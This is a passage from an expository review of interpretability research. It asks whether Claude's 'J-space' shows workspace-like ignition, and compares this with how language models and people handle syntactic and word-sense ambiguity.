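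Later loops had evidently recomputed the original answer from the rest of the text. With a blend of two countries near its threshold, however, the text would give the network little basis for favoring the original. Enforcing one country for a single loop and then removing the constraint would show whether the choice persists on its own or drifts back toward the mixture.

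## Does the Claude result amount to ignition?

Ouro switched more sharply on scrambled material than on real material, so a steep curve in Claude isn't enough to establish ignition. Workspace theory also makes predictions about repeated presentations, the losing reading, and how long the winning reading lasts, and the experiment with blended country names tests few of these.

Gurnee and colleagues observed some competition for entry into the J-space, but they say it is "unclear whether this mirrors the sharp, competitive 'ignition'" in the brain. They also have not identified what causes a representation to enter.

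Dehaene and Naccache revised their commentary as new results arrived. They corresponded with the Anthropic team in late May and early June 2026, and their first draft said that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". In their view, whether a content is present in the workspace at all should depend on whether other contents already occupy it. They proposed three tests:

- Show a model that accepts images the same picture at increasing contrast. The J-space representation should switch on at a threshold, while earlier layers respond more and more strongly.
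- Present a picture exactly at the threshold many times, and check whether the J-space responses form two clusters.
- Ask the model to hold two concepts in mind at once. If the workspace is a limited resource, one should get in the way of the other.

After that draft, Gurnee and colleagues added the experiment with blends and another in which Claude handles two mental tasks at once. Dehaene and Naccache think these additions suggest a system with limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether its limits resemble human ones. They left their sentence about ignition unchanged. That seems right, because the results with blends match two of the theory's six predictions, and the experiment didn't test the other four.

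| Prediction | Verdict for the blends |
|---|---|
| Graded early response | Met |
| All-or-none late response | Met, but ordinary sharpening would also produce it |
| Bimodal outcomes on repetition | Not tested |
| Exclusion of the losing reading | Not tested |
| Wide availability of the winner | Not tested, but plausible from work on ordinary words |
| A state that sustains itself | Not tested, and a single pass has no loop to sustain it |

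### Graded early, steep later

The first two predictions hold. In the early layers, Claude's response is roughly proportional to the mixture, though the theory requires only that it be smooth. From about L38 on, the response is nearly all-or-none.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined features, the components that their sparse autoencoders found in activations. Features aligned with the J-space are active less often than average but more strongly, at least in the second half of the workspace band. The researchers call this consistent with ignition, but it is weak evidence of all-or-none behavior because a feature that activates rarely and strongly can still respond gradually to a borderline input.

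A more serious objection is that the activation outside the J-space also becomes sharp, only later. Most of the activation lies outside the J-space, so most of what eventually switches is there too. If ignition marks entry into the workspace, one might expect the activation outside it to stay graded.

Workspace theorists can reply that ignition in the brain also amplifies activity in the circuits that first extracted the information, so specialized areas should change after the workspace does. The order of changes in Claude fits this. However, Claude's later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones, so the part of the later activations outside the J-space would have to stand in for the sensory areas. The reply also makes the theory hard to refute with this measurement, because theorists can explain the sharp change outside the J-space as amplification but could also have explained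 a graded change there as unconscious processing.

### Forty sentences are not forty repeats

Sergent and colleagues played the same borderline vowel to each listener many times, but Claude's two clusters come from different sentences. A forward pass (one run through the layers) gives the same activations for the same tokens every time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Brains may not be so different. A listener's attention and ongoing brain activity change from trial to trial, and a brain in exactly the same state might respond the same way twice. The forty sentences would then be loosely comparable to forty states of the listener. The match isn't closer because a sentence may contain real evidence for one of the countries, whereas a lapse of attention isn't evidence about which vowel is playing.

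The second test that Dehaene and Naccache propose therefore needs a source of variation, such as fresh random noise on every presentation. Noise that only shifted the blend toward one country or the other would add no information, because the outcome could be predicted exactly from the curve that Gurnee and colleagues have already measured. Noise in other directions or in the middle layers would be more informative, because it would show how much disturbance the selection can withstand.

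### Is there room for both countries?

If one country ignites, the other should be absent from the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues plotted only the higher-ranked country, so their results for the blends don't show whether the lower-ranked one disappears. Their experiments on the capacity of the J-space give some idea of how much competition to expect.

The model read lists of 80 words, and the J-lens was applied at every comma. A list word counted as present if it ranked among the top 25 in any layer of the workspace band. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at a time, however long the list became. In layer L79 alone, the number was one or two. The total for the whole band is higher because different layers can hold different words.

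With lists from a single category, by contrast, nearly all 80 words were present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. When the list moved from animals to colors, a single color word pushed out most of the animals.

Dehaene and Naccache initially worried that the J-space holds too much, because about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, while human working memory is usually thought to hold three or four items. They now think these vectors may represent a single "state of mind", which changes abruptly with the topic. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who research AI consciousness, point out that the J-lens finds only concepts that have a one-token name, so the model could be representing others that the count misses.

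Given these results, a shortage of space is unlikely to explain the blends. "France" and "China" belong to the same category, and a J-space that can represent nearly 80 animals at once should have room for two countries. Each animal may be only weakly present, since the top 25 is a loose standard. Still, it is easier to explain why one country usually dominates if the network is identifying a single word than if two countries are competing for a limited workspace.

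The two-task experiment produced clearer interference. Claude copied a fixed sentence while concentrating either on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or on one concept and the calculation 3² − 2. Gurnee and colleagues looked at tokens where the J-lens showed one task and checked how often it also showed the other. For comparison, they used prompts that gave each task on its own.

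| Combination | Both at the same token | Expected if the tasks ignore each other |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts appeared at the same token almost as often as expected. In one example, words for citrus fruits and farm animals alternated in the J-lens ranking at the token "ook" of "crookedly". A concept and a computed answer appeared at the same token less than a third as often as expected. With the same sentence, the concept appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on".

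The interference between a concept and a calculation resembles a well-known human effect, in which people who have to do two tasks in quick succession delay the second. Claude seems to move one task to another token instead. With both tasks, the computed answer reached the J-lens's top five somewhere in the response on 72% of trials, a moderate drop from 95% when the calculation was the only task.

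The finding that two concepts can coexist freely fits workspace theory less well, because Dehaene and Naccache describe the human workspace as attending to one representation at a time. They could reply that the two concepts merge into one state of mind, but citrus fruits and farm animals have little in common. Without a rule for what counts as one state, they could also use this reply to explain away almost any result.

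Combining the two experiments would test the blends more directly. If Claude read a blended country name while doing mental arithmetic, workspace theory predicts that the country would often enter the J-space late or not at all. If the layers were only doing ordinary sharpening, the arithmetic should make little difference, because sharpening requires no shared resource.

### What the rest of the model could do with the winner

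At the position of the blend, every later layer can use whatever the activation contains. Other positions can get this information only through attention, and Rahbar considers attention's flexible routing the feature most relevant to global broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues did not ask Claude any questions about the blended countries, so the evidence for wide availability comes from ordinary words.

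That evidence is fairly strong. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered "French", and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and "Franc" as the currency before the euro. But when Claude continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The rest of the activation evidently preserved the original language and was enough for routine prediction.

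With a blend, the country in the J-space might therefore determine Claude's answers to questions while traces of the other country influence the wording of the next sentence. Workspace theory allows this, because a losing reading can still affect specialized processing.

Ignition would require every question to draw on the same winner. An experimenter could test this by asking about the capital, language and currency of the blended country and finding the mixing weight at which each answer flips. If one shared selection feeds all three answers, they should flip at the same weight. If Claude named Paris as the capital and Chinese as the language for the same blend in the same sentence, there would be no single winner to broadcast.

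Just naming the country would be weaker evidence that it had entered the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 63 descriptions that implied a concept, such as croissants and the Louvre for France, and asked it either to name the concept or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's J-lens vector between L38 and L54 barely affected naming, but the model failed to avoid the concept about five times as often. Asking Claude for a country other than the one in the sentence would be a better test of whether the early workspace layers hold the winning reading.

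### Layers in place of loops

The brain keeps content in the workspace by circulating activity through loops, but a forward pass has no loops. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference, but suggest that successive layers could play a similar role. Gurnee and colleagues argue more formally that a network without loops can imitate one with loops for as many steps as it has layers, because a loop is the special case of a stack of layers in which every layer has the same weights.

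The equation for a self-exciting population illustrates this. With the same constants as before (w = 8, θ = 4), and with each layer covering half the time constant τ, it becomes

r at next layer = r + ½ × (−r + S(8r + I − 4))

This has the same form as a transformer layer, which adds its output to the old vector. Suppose activity starts at 0.02, and an input of 2 lasts for either four or six layers.

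| Activity after | Input lasts 4 layers | Input lasts 6 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 layers | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 8 layers | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | 0.03 | 0.95 |

A stack of twelve layers can produce a threshold and a state that outlasts its input, so the lack of a loop does not rule out ignition within a forward pass. But the example also shows why steepness is poor evidence for ignition. Near the threshold, once the input has ended, each layer multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1.5. The simple calculation for ordinary sharpening used the same rule and did not involve a workspace.

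A separate question is whether trained transformers work as if they applied the same layer repeatedly. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) found that the layers of many image models fall into a few phases with similar activations. They then trained replacement networks, which repeated a single block within each phase, to reproduce the original activations at every layer. For the image model DINOv2, a two-block replacement kept 96% of the accuracy of a simple classifier applied to the final activations, and a three-block one kept 98%. In DINOv2 itself, replacing a layer with one from the same phase preserved accuracy, but using one from a different phase ruined it.

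Their results on stability are closer to ignition, because the network behaved as one with stable states would. As an image passed through the layers, its activations converged on directions specific to the image's class, and small disturbances tended to correct themselves.

This makes depth a credible stand-in for recurrence in image models, but is only indirect evidence about Claude. Training also affects how repetitive the layers are. In small models, Jacobs and colleagues found that randomly skipping layers during training made the activations of different layers more similar and easier for repeated blocks to reproduce. Repetition alone does not create ignition, since a block that excites itself only weakly will settle into one state no matter how many times it runs. Two of the language models that reuse their layers, Ouro and Huginn, switched less sharply than Qwen.

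The persistence of a choice through Claude's later layers is also weak evidence of ignition. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the country would persist from L42 onward even if no later layer did anything to maintain it. The embedding of the blend persists too, so the evidence remains available to later layers, whereas the vowel in the listening experiment ended.

One could test for a self-sustaining state by removing the original embedding at about L50 and pushing the activation partway toward the other country. If the later layers restored the first choice, they would be actively maintaining it. If the activation stayed where the push left it, the residual stream would only be storing a result. Models that repeat a single block, such as the one in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026), would be convenient for a longer version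 of this test because an experimenter can add steps without adding weights.

Information can also persist from one token to the next. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the words a model writes become part of its input, which creates a kind of loop. They also suggested a test based on a form of learning in which people connect two events across a gap. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, and a variable number of distracting words separates them. Preliminary results indicate that removing J-space contents impairs performance across longer gaps but not when the two words are adjacent. This suggests that the J-space helps connect the words across the gap. It doesn't show that anything in the J-space stays active throughout, because attention can retrieve the first word at any later point.

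### Commitment in rats and language models

Thornhill (2026), in *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, looked for a difference between brains and language models in how they reach decisions. The method models each change in activity as

next state = A × current state + B × input + noise

The matrix A describes what the system does on its own. If A's largest eigenvalue is 0.9, the slowest-fading disturbance keeps 90% of its size at each step. Activity persists longer when this eigenvalue is closer to 1, so a rise at the moment of decision would bring the system slightly closer to the sustained state that ignition requires.

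Thornhill reanalyzed recordings from rats that listened to clicks on their left and right and then chose a side. The team that made the recordings had estimated when each rat committed to a choice. Thomas Luo, a member of that team, calls this "the internal moment when an animal makes up its mind" in the Simons Foundation's *Scientists Pinpoint the Moment of Decision in the Rat Brain*. The eigenvalue rose from about 0.90 before that moment to about 0.93 afterward. It rose in 75 of 115 sessions, and Thornhill describes the rise as a ramp rather than an all-or-none switch. So even in the brain, this measure does not show the abrupt change that workspace theory predicts, although committing to a choice is not necessarily the same event as conscious access.

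Five language models showed no significant rise as they generated an answer. This tells us very little, because the uncertainty ranges were 0.5 to 2.9 wide, while the median rise in rats was only 0.016. Thornhill also tried to measure persistence from layer to layer, but the method is unreliable there, since it gave about 0.5 on an artificial chain of feedforward stages where the true value was 0.

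The comparison of input and internal dynamics depends partly on how many numbers the analysis uses to describe the input. Input explained about half of the change in the language models' activity from token to token, compared with 10% in one area of the rat cortex, but the analysis described the models' input with eight numbers and the rats' with two. When Thornhill reduced the models' input to two numbers, its share in the two models tested fell from nearly 60% to about 20%, and their internal dynamics became the larger part. With eight numbers for both, the difference between rats and models remained. In the talk *Do brains and language models decide the same way?*, Thornhill warns of "a confound that looks like a finding", and a difference in the number of input dimensions could produce one.

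The most useful part is a control experiment in which Thornhill trained small artificial networks, three types with loops and three without, on a version of the click task until all had similar accuracy. Persistence rose more at commitment in the networks with loops. When the networks had to wait after the last click before responding, all three types with loops showed a larger rise than any type without. When the clicks continued to the end, only one type with loops did.

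So two networks can make equally good decisions while only one holds its choice in a persistent state. The networks without loops still had access to the clicks during the delay, just as a transformer can attend to an earlier word. Claude might likewise answer every question about a blended country correctly without a self-sustaining representation of it. Correct answers would support the fifth prediction but not the sixth.

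### A set, a stream or a workspace

Much of the disagreement about the J-space depends on how much the word "workspace" implies. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three increasingly strong claims. The first is that a language model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has. The third is that the stream has the full structure that workspace theory describes, including specialized modules that all receive the same broadcast. They find strong evidence for the first claim and some signs of the second, but those signs do not yet convince them.

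They apply these distinctions to the J-space as a whole, not to the blends, but each claim implies different results for the blends. The claim of a privileged set would require only that Claude can report and reason with the country it settled on. It would not require a sharp transition, because the model's reportable representations could build up gradually.

For a stream, Butlin and colleagues also expect competition for entry, and they expect what is already in the stream to influence what enters next. To test for that influence, one could put "Europe" into the J-space just before a blend of France and China and see whether the threshold moves. The rest of the activation would have to stay the same, because ordinary context can favor France without involving the J-space. The entry mechanism should also be general. If countries entered through some circuits and numbers through others, and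 neither influenced the other, both could switch sharply even if the J-space were a mere set.

A full workspace would have to send the winning country to separate modules that otherwise work independently. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that Claude's processing outside the J-space consists of such modules, so no result with blends could show on its own that Claude has a full workspace. Butlin and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because they think some of the theory's architectural requirements may be specific to humans.

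Nanda accepts that models have an internal space for intermediate results but takes no strong position on whether it is a global workspace. He finds the paper's claims about the structure of this space largely plausible, including those based on the experiment with blends. But he suspects that some of the evidence has other explanations or would not generalize to other models.

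## Words and sentences with two meanings

Ordinary language can test whether the results with blends generalize. An ambiguous sentence is made of intact, familiar words, and what comes later often settles which reading is right. A network that chose a reading as early and as sharply as Claude does with a blended country name would often choose the wrong one. Language models mostly seem to keep both readings open in these cases, although the evidence is better for sentences than for single words.

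### One fragment, two parses

The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" has two parses, or grammatical analyses.

| | Object reading | Subject reading |
|---|---|---|
| What the politician signed | The bill | Something unstated |
| Where the first clause ends | After "bill" | After "signed" |
| Role of "the bill" | Object of "signed" | Subject of the next clause |
| Possible continuation | ", reporters left" | "was sent to the archive" |

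Most people adopt the object reading and slow down when they reach "was". A comma after "signed" would prevent the mistake. "The guitarist knew the song" is similarly ambiguous, because the sentence could end there or continue with "was too long", but it slows people down less.

If a language model has committed to the object reading by the time it reaches "bill", it should give "was" almost no probability as the next word.

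### Letting the model finish the sentence

An early test of this, *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (Aina and Linzen, 2021), had GPT-2 and an older recurrent network (an LSTM) complete such fragments, then checked which reading the completions implied. The fragments came from experiments on human readers, and each model wrote 100 random completions per fragment. A parsing program classified the completions, and its labels matched those of human linguists in 91% to 99% of the cases they checked, depending on the type of ambiguity.

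For fragments like "The employees understood the contract", an average of 27% of GPT-2's completions and 19% of the LSTM's treated the final noun as the subject of a new clause, as in "the contract would be changed". For fragments like "Even though the band left the party", the figures were only 3% and 4%. In a third type, a word could be either a noun or a verb, like "suit" in "Mary thinks that the pants suit". On average, about 40% of completions used the verb reading, but the share varied widely between fragments.

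The model completed most individual fragments, such as "understood the contract", in both ways, so these averages can't be explained just by the model committing to one reading for some fragments and to the other for the rest. A given fragment produces the same activations every time, and only the random choice of words differs between completions, so the activation at "contract" must have left both continuations possible.

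An earlier cue, such as "that" before "the contract", moved nearly all the completions to the correct reading. When the cue came after the ambiguous noun, the models sometimes continued as though the opening clause had not ended. Given "As the couple danced the tango began", GPT-2 treated "the tango" as the subject of "began" but then added another main clause, ", the paparazzi swooned". About 25% of GPT-2's completions in this condition had the same problem, compared with 8% of the LSTM's. Aina and Linzen compare this to people's tendency to retain parts of a reading that the sentence has ruled out.

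### Features for both parses

A model might give both continuations some probability just because both are common after similar words, without analyzing the grammar. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) therefore looked for the internal features responsible for these probabilities. They mainly studied the six-layer model Pythia-70m and repeated much of the work on the larger Gemma-2-2b.

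For each fragment, they recorded the probabilities of a token that fits the object reading (a comma or period) and one that fits the subject reading ("was"). They then used sparse autoencoders to find features, and estimated how much the gap between the two probabilities would change if they set each feature to zero:

estimated effect = the feature's activation × average slope of the gap

The slope is how fast the gap changes as the feature's activation changes. The researchers averaged it over several values between zero and the feature's actual activation, because the slope at a single point can be misleading. For example, a feature with an activation of 0.4 and an average slope of 0.5 has an estimated effect of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

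The estimated effect exceeded the cutoff of 0.1 for 65 features on fragments like "signed the bill" and for 155 on fragments like "knew the song". The researchers examined all of these features by hand. Most were in the early layers and responded to a single word, such as "the". In the upper layers, many responded to grammatical roles. One detected objects, another detected the subjects of embedded clauses, and a third detected places where a subordinate clause could end.

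To test whether Pythia-70m kept both readings, Hanna and Mueller looked at the interpretable features in its layers 3 to 5. On the ambiguous fragments, more than half of the features for each reading were active, with average activations from 0.27 to 0.41. This much activity is meaningful because each feature in a sparse autoencoder is inactive on nearly all inputs.

At least some fragments must have activated features for both readings at once, because the average shares for the two groups were both above 50%. If each fragment had activated features for only one reading, those averages could have added up to at most 100%.

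A second method gave a similar result. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the grammatical relation between two words from their activations. The probe gave both parses a moderate probability at every layer except the last, where it worked poorly. This evidence is weaker because the probe also gave some probability to the wrong parse in sentences that allowed only one, so some of the apparent uncertainty may have come from the probe itself.

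### Changing the parse

Active features might not affect what the model writes. Hanna and Mueller tested this by changing the features during a forward pass. For "After the politician signed the bill", they turned the subject detectors up and the object detectors off at "bill", and moved the signal for the end of the clause from "bill" to "signed". The model then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. The opposite changes made it favor the object reading of "The guitarist knew the song". Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. The results held on a larger set of nearly 16,000 sentences.

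In Gemma-2-2b, the same kind of intervention reversed the model's preference on "signed the bill" but had a less natural effect on "knew the song". The probability of a period rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, and that of "was" fell to about one in a billion. The period was then more likely than "was", but almost all of the probability must have been on other tokens.

Large artificial changes show that the features can control the parse, but not that the weaker reading has any influence at its normal strength. The way the researchers selected the features is better evidence of that influence. They chose features whose removal, starting from their normal activations, would noticeably change the probabilities, and these included features for both readings.

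The features the researchers found are only part of the mechanism. Faithfulness measures how much of the gap between the two continuations these features reproduce, and a value of 1 means they reproduce it exactly. It was 0.20 for "knew the song" and 3.48 for "signed the bill", where the researchers probably missed many features that favor the object reading. They estimate that a value close to 1 would require many hundreds of features. The features they found are enough to show that both readings are present, but not to measure their relative strength.

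The two studies also differ on which reading of "knew the song" is more likely. GPT-2 mostly completed such fragments with the object reading, while Pythia-70m gave more probability to the subject reading. This may partly be because Hanna and Mueller compared only the probability of a period with that of "was", which leaves out other continuations that fit the object reading, such as "very well" and "by heart". That can't explain the whole difference, because the probe also favored the subject reading.

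### Questions about the finished sentence

When the next word rules out the reading a person has chosen, they can go back and correct it, but they often fail to. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, many people still agree that the boy fed the chicken.

Hanna and Mueller put similar questions to their models. Pythia-70m gave the same answer to nearly every question, so they continued with Gemma-2-2b, which answered 83% of questions correctly for sentences like "knew the song" and 71% for those like "signed the bill". The features that influenced its answers barely overlapped with those that influenced its next-word predictions (0% and 0.2% for the two types of sentence), although they should have overlapped if the model had relied on its earlier parse. Turning the subject and object detectors up or down also barely changed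 the accuracy. Many of the features that did affect the answers favored "Yes" or "No", and some of them usually responded to expressions such as "Certainly".

The parse that guided Gemma-2-2b's next word apparently had little effect on the model's answer to a question soon afterward. Workspace theory predicts nearly the opposite, that a winning reading will be widely available. Gemma-2-2b is small by current standards, however, and a model that reasons more reliably about sentences might make more use of the parse.

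Because of causal masking, a model like Gemma-2-2b can correct its parse only at "was" or later. In bidirectional models, each position can draw on the words after it, so the activations of earlier words do change. *When Only Time Will Tell* (2024) found that adding a second noun, which can turn the noun before it into a modifier, changed these activations at every layer. It also compared ambiguous sentences in causal models with versions that resolved the ambiguity in advance. The activations differed in the intermediate layers, which the paper attributes to the model not having committed to a reading. But a model that had committed to the wrong reading would also produce a difference, so the features that Hanna and Mueller found are better evidence.

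Models that write out their reasoning can also go back to a sentence by mentioning it again. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote somewhat longer reasoning for garden-path sentences than for simpler counterparts. The extra length could come from rereading or from checking unfamiliar wording. A model that keeps both readings open may still end up with the wrong one. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) found that both people and a large set of language models had trouble with questions about garden-path sentences. The models had similar trouble paraphrasing or drawing the sentences.

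### Why training rewards hedging

Training directly favors language models that keep both readings open. It penalizes a model according to the surprisal of each word, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. Suppose that a fragment continues with a comma 90% of the time and with "was" the other 10%. A model that assigns these probabilities has an average surprisal of 0.47 bits. A model that assigns 99.9% to the comma and 0.1% to "was" does slightly better when the comma comes but much worse when "was" comes, so its average surprisal is 1.0 bits, about twice as much.

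When the context leaves real doubt, the best prediction is an average over the parses, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(next word) = Σ P(next word | parse) × P(parse)

The sum covers every parse that fits the words so far. A model doesn't have to calculate it explicitly, but it has to end up with similar probabilities, which is hard if an earlier layer has discarded one of the parses.

A model is under no such pressure to keep both readings of a blended country name, since the next word rarely depends on which country it is. The same model could therefore switch sharply between readings of a blended name and stay uncertain about how to parse a sentence.

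### Do people keep fewer parses?

Language models' surprisal greatly underestimates how much garden-path sentences slow readers down. In a study by Huang and colleagues with 2,000 participants, people read "The girl fed the lamb was upset" more slowly than an unambiguous version with "who was" before "fed". The delay totaled more than 300 milliseconds over three words, starting at "was". For GPT-2, the ambiguity added about 4 bits of surprisal. On ordinary sentences, each extra bit goes with about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so GPT-2's surprisal predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds.

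One possible explanation is that models keep more parses than people do. A person who had dropped the correct parse would find "was" nearly impossible, while a model that had kept it would not. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict both the words of a sentence and its parse. These models let the experimenter set how many parses they keep after each word, a number called the beam width. The researchers tried twelve widths from 1 to 1,000 in 20 trained models.

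An invented example shows how the width could matter. Suppose the subject reading has a probability of 10% and makes "was" 20% likely, while the object reading has a probability of 90% and makes "was" 0.1% likely.

| Parses kept | Probability of "was" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.021 | 5.6 bits |
| Object reading only | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

Dropping the subject reading adds 4.4 bits, which at 2 milliseconds per bit is still only about 9 milliseconds. A delay of 300 milliseconds would require 150 bits, which no plausible probability for "was" would produce.

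The real models behaved much the same way. The extra surprisal from the ambiguity was generally largest when the model kept about 2 to 10 parses, and it declined and then leveled off as the beam got wider. It was smallest when the model kept only one parse, because that parse was usually so poor that the disambiguating word was about equally surprising in the ambiguous and unambiguous versions.

At every width, the predicted delays were far smaller than the human ones. They were too small even when Timkey and colleagues calculated them only from parses with the wrong reading, because a word that should have been ungrammatical on that reading still got too much probability. The number of parses therefore can't explain the difference between models and people, at least for grammars of this kind. Timkey and colleagues suggest that people spend extra time reanalyzing the sentence, which surprisal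 does not capture.

The researchers found another problem with the idea that people keep only a few parses. On ordinary sentences, surprisal predicted reading times better as the beam got wider, with little improvement beyond a width of about 25. If people had a fixed limit, the width that best fits ordinary reading should also produce the largest garden-path effects, but it does not. A long delay at "was" is therefore poor evidence that a reader had kept only one parse, though this result doesn't settle the decades-long debate among psycholinguists over how many parses people keep.

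### How context selects a sense of "bank"

For single words, the context that selects a sense often comes before the word. In "She liked the marinated lamb", a network can use "marinated" to interpret "lamb" as food. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, identified some of the parts of attention that carry this information to "lamb".

Researchers tested Pythia models on pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes the sense of another, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which copies information from its own selection of earlier positions. In Pythia-14M, the smallest model, one head in layer 3 put an average of 76% of its attention on the word that indicated the correct sense. During training, its attention to such words grew at around the same time as the model's ability to separate the senses. Disabling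 the heads that the researchers identified made the model worse at separating them. The effect was clearer in Pythia-14M than in Pythia-410M, which may have more ways of separating the senses.

Some of these heads seem to have learned something simpler than finding the relevant cue. The cue always came just before the ambiguous noun, so a head would do well by simply looking one word back. When Rivière and Trott inserted words such as "kind of" or changed the cue's part of speech, the heads in the small model became unreliable, but several in the larger model still found the cue.

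The separation between senses was also graded, much as it is in people's judgments. The researchers compared the distance between two activations for the same word with people's ratings of how related the two uses were. In the best model, Pythia-6.9B, distances accounted for 60% of the variation in the ratings, close to the 64% they give as the human level. A network that treated every pair of uses as either the same or different could not match the ratings this well, but one that combined all-or-none choices with varying distances between senses could.

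*ICA Lens* (2026) followed four uses of "bank" in one paragraph through GPT-2 Small. In later layers, components for companies and investment appeared in the financial uses, while a use about a river combined components for water, location and outdoor space. The change was a shift in the mixture of many components, with no single switch from one sense to the other.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* measured how far apart two uses of a word are at different depths. The measure, cosine distance, is 0 if two activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. These are the typical distances for words with unrelated meanings:

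| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The late activations are closer together than the middle ones, but they lead to the most different next-word predictions. Two activations can therefore be close by this measure and still represent different senses.

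The researchers copied the ambiguous word's activation from one sentence into the other to see at which layers it determines the prediction. Copying it at an early layer changed little. When they copied it at a middle layer, roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the model's top ten predictions matched those of the source sentence, and at a late layer about 95% did. The late-layer result is almost inevitable because few layers remain that could change the prediction. The middle-layer result is more informative because it suggests that much of the relevant context has already reached the word by then.

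The study's sentences make it hard to tell how much of this concerns word senses. One pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In the first sentence, only "The" comes before "bank", so the activation there can't reflect the river. In the copying experiment, one pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These are identical up to and including "bank", so the activations at that word must be identical too, and exchanging them could have no effect. Other pairs, such as "the dark cloud" and "the data cloud", put the cue first, though. As a control, the researchers moved words around within a sentence, which changed the activations much less. But the sentences for the two senses often differ in all their other words too, and the distance between their activations reflects all of those differences.

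None of these experiments shows whether the losing sense is still present. The activations for two uses can be far apart even if the financial "bank" retains a trace of the river sense. Some image generators draw both senses of a word in one picture, which suggests that a text's wording alone does not always remove the other sense. The experiments also do not measure how steeply the choice depends on the evidence. Measuring that would require a series of contexts that move in small steps from rivers to money, in place of the mixing weight used for blends.

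### Both senses of "bugs"

Psychologists can test whether the losing sense is active in people. In 1979, David Swinney had people listen to sentences while deciding whether strings of letters on a screen were words. One passage mentioned "spiders, roaches, and other bugs". Right after hearing "bugs", people recognized both "ant" and "spy" faster than an unrelated word, "sew". The listening-device sense was evidently active even though the context had ruled it out. Three syllables later, people still recognized "ant" faster than "sew", but not "spy".

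This suggests that people briefly activate both senses and then keep the one that fits. Later work showed that the process also depends on how common each sense is. In 1988, Susan Duffy, Robin Morris and Keith Rayner tracked people's eyes as they read ambiguous words. When the earlier context was neutral, readers looked longer at words with two equally common senses than at unambiguous words, as though the senses were competing. They did not look longer at words with one dominant sense, apparently because they adopted that sense by default.

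The pattern reversed when the earlier context favored one sense. Readers no longer spent extra time on words with two equally common senses, because the context indicated which one was meant. But they slowed down when the context favored the rarer sense of an unbalanced word, such as the wine sense of "port". The dominant sense apparently became active anyway, and the rarer sense had to overcome it.

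A network starts out similarly, since a word's embedding has to serve all its senses, and training probably fits it best to the common ones. A version of Swinney's experiment would be easy to run on a language model. One could give the model the passage about spiders and roaches and check, at each layer, whether words related to spying can be read from the activations at "bugs" and at the next few words. If they could be read only in early layers, the network would resemble Swinney's listeners. But the effects of layer and word position would have to be analyzed separately, because a sense that has disappeared from the top layer at "bugs" may still be available to later words through attention to lower layers.

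### A sign that the text needs interpreting

Hanna and Mueller point out that a network can represent two readings without recognizing that the text is ambiguous. Features for both readings may be active simply because both continuations are likely. To understand a pun, a reader must also notice that both meanings are intended.

A July 2026 experiment on Qwen3.6-27B found a possible sign of such recognition. The researchers fitted a Jacobian lens to the model and applied it to jokes, poems, crossword clues and other texts whose meaning or context is not obvious. In the middle layers, the lens often showed a Chinese token that means "what does this mean", along with three similar tokens. After "the drummer boy kept the marching column in line", these tokens came up just before words such as "poem" and "song". When the researchers put "A poem:" in front of the text, the four tokens mostly disappeared.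 The tokens therefore seem to reflect that the model has not yet worked out what kind of text it is reading.

The researchers then pushed the activations away from the directions for these tokens and had the model respond to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Normally it explained the pun on "beat", which can mean to surpass or to whisk. After the push, it instead praised boiled eggs as a nutritious breakfast. The model also recognized fewer rhymes and fewer hints at wordplay. Pushing in random directions had little or no effect, even though the researchers used the strongest push that still left the responses coherent.

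Just removing the tokens' directions from the activations generally changed nothing. The researchers think this is because the lens finds these directions only approximately, so removal leaves some of the signal, which a push in the opposite direction cancels. Alternatively, the push may disrupt a broader tendency to look for hidden meanings. In either case, the experiment is evidence about the search for a second meaning, not about how the model stores the two senses of "beat". The model may have represented both throughout and only failed to mention one.

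The researchers found a related token for open questions. When they asked the model where John went after running out of pencils, the lens often showed a Chinese token for "most likely", and the model listed several kinds of shop. When they suppressed the token, the model more often gave one answer, such as a stationery store. This suggests that a language model can have something like a setting for how many possibilities to offer, separate from the possibilities. The model could then give a single definite answer because that setting changed, even if it still represented the alternatives.

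### Readings that the model doesn't know

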